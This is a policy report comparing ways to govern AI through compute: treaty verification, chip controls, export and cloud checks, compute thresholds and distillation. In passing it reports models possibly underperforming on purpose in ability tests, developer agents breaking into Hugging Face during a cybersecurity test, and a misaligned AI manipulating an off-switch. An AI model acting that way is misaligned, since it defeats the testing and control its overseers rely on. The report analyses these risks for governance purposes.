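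Verifying limits on AI training resembles nuclear inspection in several ways. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it for a bomb if they run longer, and a cluster can exceed a training limit in the same way. Both industries have a few bottlenecks where inspectors can track what goes in and out. The staff needed may also be similar. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could police a limit of 10^25 operations across 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If all of them were as fast as Shavit assumed, policing the same limit would take about 470 inspectors, and lowering it to 10^24 would raise that to about 4,700.

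Chips are harder to find than uranium because they aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders won't pick them up. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but they can't tell from a file of model weights how many operations were used to produce it. Anyone who obtains the file can also copy it, so discovering a violation afterward may not undo the damage. Ansari adds that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has serious gaps.

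An AI agreement would also differ politically from the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it would have to cover the leaders in AI, the United States and China. The treaty's compulsory inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers are exempt. The START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles, are a closer precedent. Shavit notes that Russia accepted random inspections in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

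### Chips outside the system

Inspecting declared chips does not reveal a secret data center. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits get lower. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A program that searches satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four below that size. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

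At 40% of capacity, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, so a country trying to break that limit quickly would need a site that satellites can probably see. But 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 29 days and match Kimi K2.5's training in less than six months, so satellites would be much less useful for enforcing the strictest proposals. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the analysis assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

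Many chips that could fill such a site already exist. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest. That would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for 40 clusters of 25,000 chips each. Inspectors could fit new controls to the chips they find. Scher and Thiergart suggest sealing each chip in a tamper-proof box with a secure processor. They think this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

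New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory for frontier chips is currently infeasible. The agreement would still have to cover China's known factories, where Huawei's output is growing. New chips may also become harder to track. Ansari estimates that between about 2032 and 2036, manufacturing could become too widespread for this kind of control. He also expects that the chip functions a treaty most needs will take at least six to eight years, so they might arrive too late.

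Inspectors would also need to make sure a factory wasn't producing sabotaged chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If a government slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 63%. With the 25,000 needed for a large training cluster, the chance would be almost 100%, but with 25 it would be only 2.5%. Since 25 chips can run a trillion-weight model, testing would protect a limit on training much better than a rule about who may use a finished model.

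### Who would hold the keys?

The records are only as trustworthy as the firmware that makes them, and the manufacturer signs the firmware. Beijing could reasonably fear that Washington would get Nvidia to sign a version for American data centers that did not record incriminating activity. Washington would have the same fear about Beijing and Huawei.

The flexible guarantee would require several governments to sign each update, but that wouldn't protect against a weakness hidden in the device itself. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could each design and make a secure processor, and that every device could contain both. If the two processors gave different results, the device would lock. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor, but both would have to trust the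 mechanism that compares them and the enclosure that protects it. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

Shared keys could also give each side a veto. If both governments had to approve every large training run, either could block the other's runs by not replying. No prototype of such a system exists, and Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among its unsolved problems. Letting runs proceed after a deadline would remove the veto, but a run could then start without the other side's consent.

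### Verification without special chips

Inspectors can avoid most of these problems by relying less on the chip. Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors access can often substitute for technology. Countries could immediately start declaring sites, counting chips and installing cameras, whereas secure location reports from the chips were at least two years away when Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024.

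Inspectors could also limit how chips are used, which counting them doesn't reveal. Scher and Thiergart propose a version of the limit on communication between chips that BIS floated in 2023. It would divide a data center into groups of 128 chips, with connections between groups fast enough for answering users' questions in text but too slow for training a large model. Unlike the BIS design, this version would rely on ordinary networking equipment, and inspectors would check the cables. It would therefore work on chips already in use, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. If new training methods made the limit too loose, the parties could change the networking equipment without replacing the chips. The main drawback is that such slow connections might also block legitimate work with images and video.

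Inspectors could also review the code running on a chip once while measuring its power use, to learn the pattern that permitted work produces, and then watch for changes. Without that review, a government could disguise training as ordinary use by running it perhaps 20% slower. Interviews and rewards for whistleblowers could expose violations that no instrument would detect, including work at undeclared sites.

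The drawback of inspections is that foreign inspectors would have to enter some of a country's most sensitive buildings. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Chips that report on themselves would make an agreement less intrusive, which might make it easier to sign. But governments that wanted a verified agreement in the next few years would have to rely mainly on inspectors.

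### What have the United States and China discussed?

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. That November in Lima, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment did not limit AI training or include any means of checking compliance.

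After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry said it would cover AI's risks and benefits (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. On November 17 the talks were still due, and neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or how serious an incident would have to be to warrant an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

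None of these meetings produced a limit on training, so there has been nothing to verify. The announced subjects of the new dialogue do not include verification. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents but no comprehensive rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel, also reported by VOA, that the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

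Even an incident channel would first require each government to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy who spoke to VOA. In November, American officials were still looking for ways to persuade companies to do so.

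## How do hardware measures compare with regulating models or software directly?

Export controls, cloud checks and most schemes for verifying a treaty assume that computing power ("compute") is easier to control than the rest of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) makes the fullest case for this. Its 19 authors included researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Cambridge. The paper starts from the fact that a developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy for almost nothing, while compute comes from machines that somebody has to build, house and power.

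"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence," a 2024 paper, rates compute highly on four properties: governments can detect it, keep people from using it, and measure it, and only a few companies make the chips. Data and algorithms get no high ratings. Trained models get one high rating because few organizations can make the best models, which also makes it practical to regulate their developers.

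### How well do the four properties hold up?

A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Governments can find sites of that size, but telling what the machines inside are doing is much harder. According to Ansari, software that monitors power use, network traffic and similar signals has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy. If a cloud provider ran 1,000 large jobs, ten of them training runs, software with that accuracy would catch nine or ten of the training runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work.

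Compute is also easy to withhold, because whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and two people can't use the same capacity at once. Algorithms are harder to withhold, and the US government failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. But only the holder of a chip can withhold it, so BIS has no control over an ordinary chip in a smuggler's warehouse. The remaining advantage of controlling hardware is that smugglers have to move every chip, while a thief has to copy a model only once.

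Measurement works better for chips than for models. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, but regulators still depend on the developer's own figures for the compute used to train a particular model.

The AI chip supply chain is highly concentrated. In 2020 TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers, and Nvidia has had more than 90% of the market for data center AI processors. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between six and 59 manufacturers. This concentration gives a few governments unusual power over AI hardware, but it could change. Sastry and colleagues warned that denying China chips would encourage it to build a separate supply chain, and Huawei's growing output is a step in that direction.

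The authors recommended using this power sparingly. They would exempt small-scale computing, review any limits at least once a year, and reserve compute controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterward, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. They called enforcement by the chip itself "highly speculative" and expected rules on deployment to be part of any system. One of them, Haydn Belfield, went further in *Artificial intelligence*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the report, saying that governing models as companies deploy them could be "like chasing shadows". The report supports only the weaker claim that rules on deployment aren't enough by themselves.

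### Is compute a good guide to danger?

Controlling compute prevents harm only if the models that use the most of it are the dangerous ones. Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and danger is weak and changing quickly. She pointed out that small models were overtaking much larger ones. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion weights, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores among small models rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

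She also objected that nobody had justified the choice of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so a government can't know whether it has chosen the right threshold.

These comparisons of small and large models are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they appear, because they count weights rather than operations. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 8 billion weights takes as much compute to train as one with 176 billion if it trains on 22 times as much text. Some of the progress in small models may therefore come from longer training, which a compute threshold would count.

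Hooker's example from biology is stronger. Biden's order applied its lower threshold of 10^23 operations only to models trained primarily on biological sequences. A developer could have avoided it by keeping those sequences just under half of the training data. At least one model had already exceeded the threshold by a factor of six, but it did not seem clearly more dangerous than its predecessors.

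Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, which tends to increase its abilities, which in turn tends to increase risk, but none of these links is exact. They therefore want governments to use compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of a model's abilities would then determine which precautions its developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that a compute threshold shouldn't determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

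Ability tests can't easily replace the filter, because a developer can't test a model before training it. The developer can also choose tests that its model will pass, and some models might deliberately underperform on them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for known dangers don't address unknown ones.

The first-filter argument works best for reporting duties, since a false alarm only means some paperwork and testing for the company. Hooker's criticism is stronger against a rule that forbids all training above a fixed amount of compute, as several proposed treaties would.

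Her own solution is a moving threshold, under which regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures. This would keep the workload manageable. For fixed thresholds, by contrast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. But under her proposal, regulators could miss dangerous models, because a model's rank doesn't determine how dangerous it is. If companies released 200 models in a year and regulators examined the top 5%, they would skip the eleventh-ranked model even if it was more dangerous than anything from the year before.

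### How efficiency gains weaken a fixed limit

Suppose that a model with a certain dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today. As researchers find better methods, the same ability takes less compute. After two years, the requirement would be:

- If efficiency improves threefold a year: 10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25
- If it improves sixfold a year: 10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

The slower rate is close to the estimate that MIRI cited in 2024. At that rate, the model would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 25 months, compared with 15 months at the faster rate.

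The effect on hardware measures is just as large. A developer that now needs 25,000 H100s for 116 days would need about 2,800 for the same period two years later, or about 700 at the faster rate. A site with 2,800 H100s uses roughly 4 megawatts, so the satellite program that missed sites below 10 megawatts would probably not detect it. A cluster of 700 H100s is smaller than the 758 that a foreign data center can provide to Chinese companies under BIS's November rule before its supplier needs a license.

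The cost falls even faster because chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, and they cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. With both trends combined, the same ability would cost about $4 million after two years at the slower rate and $1 million at the faster one.

The leading developers' largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, which would take them from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 operations in the same two years. A rising threshold could therefore keep covering the most advanced models while older abilities spread to developers with less compute. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute controls may delay the spread of an ability rather than prevent it.

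Critics also think that thresholds speed up this process. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that they give companies another reason to use less compute. That is probably true, but the effect must be small, since saving tens of millions of dollars on a training run is already a strong incentive.

### Distillation and computing at run time

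A developer can also save compute through distillation, in which a large "teacher" model writes examples that a smaller "student" model trains on. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from the law firm Fenwick, notes that the student could be nearly as capable as the teacher while its training stays below 10^25 operations.

The EU's AI Act partly anticipates this, because its preamble counts the compute used to generate training data. But that may not be enough. Suppose a teacher model with one trillion weights generates one trillion tokens of examples. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so generating the examples takes 2 × 10^24 operations. A student model with 100 billion weights is then trained on those examples and nine trillion tokens of other text, which takes 6 × 10^24. The total is 8 × 10^24, still below the threshold.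 As Fenwick points out, the Commission could classify the student by its abilities instead.

A developer can also distill a rival's model by paying for its answers and training a new model on them. Export controls and location checks don't address this, since the developer never possesses the rival's chips. The company that sells access to the rival's model is best placed to notice a customer requesting unusually large amounts of text.

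*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a similar problem with inference compute, which is used when a model runs. A model that works on a question for longer, or tries many answers and picks the best, may match one with much more training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, so a model trained with 10^25 operations might perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

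These gains have limits. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a model at GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its usual run-time compute. A threshold could include run-time compute, but whether a model exceeded the threshold would then depend on how each customer used the model.

When models use a lot of compute at run time, controls on chips could also limit the scale of an attack, even if they can't keep the attacker from obtaining the model. Someone with stolen weights can run a trillion-weight model on about 25 chips. But if a difficult task takes 100 times as much computing as an ordinary answer, those chips can complete only a hundredth as many difficult tasks as ordinary answers in the same time. A person who wanted thousands of agents working at once would need a data center.

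### Six kinds of measure compared

Sastry and colleagues expect controls built into hardware to resist tampering better than those in software, which are easier to update but also easier for the owner to alter. All the measures involve similar trade-offs. The ratings in the table are rough judgments based on each measure's record or, for untried chip-level controls, on their design.

| Measure | What it reaches | Precision | Enforceability abroad | Delay before it works | Main costs |
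|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-level controls | Chips that have the function | Low to medium; shows place or quantity more easily than purpose | Potentially good, if the owner can't remove them | Months for location checks, years for most others | Development, security flaws, buyers' distrust |
| Export controls | Sales of chips and chipmaking machines | Low; depends on country and buyer | Medium; smugglers and front companies get around them | Weeks to months | Lost sales, investigators, encouragement to foreign rivals |
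| Cloud checks | Rented chips | Medium; shows the customer and amount of computing | Medium; foreign operators need American chips but may not cooperate | Months | Paperwork, loss of privacy |
| Developer duties | Models made or sold where the law applies | High, if the tests are good | Low, except for developers that want access to the market | Often years | Testing, slower releases |
| Weight controls | Theft, export or publication of trained models | Medium | Low once a copy is abroad | Months for new models; too late for published ones | Less open research and competition |
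| Rules on use | Particular harmful acts and the services that enable them | High | Low without help from foreign authorities | Short where laws exist, but often after the harm | Monitoring, investigations |

A measure's value depends heavily on who is causing the danger, as four cases show.

### A novice using a hosted model

Export controls and location checks would not stop a person with no laboratory training from asking a chatbot for help growing a pathogen if the chatbot runs on chips that its developer obtained legally. The conversation would also use too little computing to stand out. A trillion-weight model would perform about 4 × 10^18 operations to write 200 answers of 10,000 tokens each, or less than three hours' work for one H100.

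The developer can do much more. It can test the model before release, train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious ones and close the user's account. If the novice gets useful answers anyway, a DNA supplier can still reject the order. A compute threshold helps only by identifying, months earlier, which developers should have to run the tests.

### A state laboratory with diverted chips

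Hardware measures would be the most useful option if a foreign weapons laboratory obtained 25,000 H100s through front companies, ignored American and European rules for developers, and had a government that wouldn't prosecute it. Export controls would have failed to stop the purchase, but they would probably have made the chips more expensive and harder to replace. Location checks could reveal that the chips were missing if the authorities knew where they should be. An operating license could stop the chips from working, but only if the laboratory couldn't disable it. CNAS acknowledged that existing designs aren't ready for such an opponent.

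If export controls had been more successful and the laboratory had only 1,000 chips, a training run of 10^26 operations would take nearly eight years. But the laboratory could download Kimi K2.5 and fine-tune it for military work. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute used in a model's main training run, which the 1,000 chips could supply in less than two days. Losing 96% of its chips would therefore keep the laboratory from training its own frontier model but would barely delay it in fine-tuning an existing one.

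### A downloaded model without safeguards

A criminal can download an open-weight model and train away its refusals. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 with one processor and $200. A criminal in the United States who uses a few chips at home needs no export license and has no cloud provider to check his identity. If he rents the chips, an identity check might give investigators his name later.

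The best opportunity to intervene was before publication. A law could have required the developer to test the model with its refusals removed and withhold the weights if it proved too dangerous. This would have worked on an American developer but probably not on a Chinese one with no business in the United States. Chip controls might have kept the Chinese developer from training the model, although Kimi K2.5 shows how much a company can do with modest compute.

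Once a model's weights are public, governments have to make the model less useful for causing harm. Software companies can fix flaws, DNA suppliers can screen orders, and police can investigate attackers.

### A developer's own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. Location checks, export licenses and customer checks could all have worked perfectly without preventing the incident, because it didn't require smuggled chips or a stolen model.

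A remote off-switch would have added little, because a developer can already stop agents on computers it controls if it notices what they are doing. A switch that outsiders could operate might even create a new danger, because Sastry and colleagues warned that a misaligned AI system could manipulate it. They also recognized in 2024 that models used only inside a company could cause serious harm, since such models may have access to private code and their own weights.

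The relevant rules here are those that require the developer to isolate the agents from outside systems during training and testing, monitor them while they work, and be able to stop them quickly. Outside evaluators could check these arrangements, and an incident report could help other companies avoid the same mistake. Advance notice of large training runs would also help, because a regulator could ask about containment before the agents existed.

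### Which measures work together?

Compute thresholds and ability tests work well together. Regulators can use the threshold to decide which models to look at early, and the tests to see whether their concern was justified. Regulators also need the power to examine models below the threshold, as the European Commission can, to deal with distilled and specialized models. They could check developers' own compute figures against cloud billing records, at least for training on rented chips.

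Export controls need several supporting measures. A company that can't buy chips may smuggle or rent them. Location checks can expose the smuggling, and customer checks can expose the renting. The company may also buy or rent through a subsidiary, so both the seller and the cloud provider need to know who owns the customer. BIS has been adding these measures one at a time since 2022, usually after buyers had found the gaps they address.

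Chip controls also depend on the security of model weights, since a rival that steals a finished model doesn't need the chips to train it. Protecting weights from theft is therefore one of the best complements to export controls, and governments can do it without deciding whether developers may publish their weights.

Controls on both chips and weights delay dangerous uses of AI, so their value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Sastry and colleagues recommended using the most powerful, well-controlled computers to develop defenses against models that governments can't control. Defenses against biological attacks might include better DNA screening and faster vaccine development, which would help even if the attacker never used AI.
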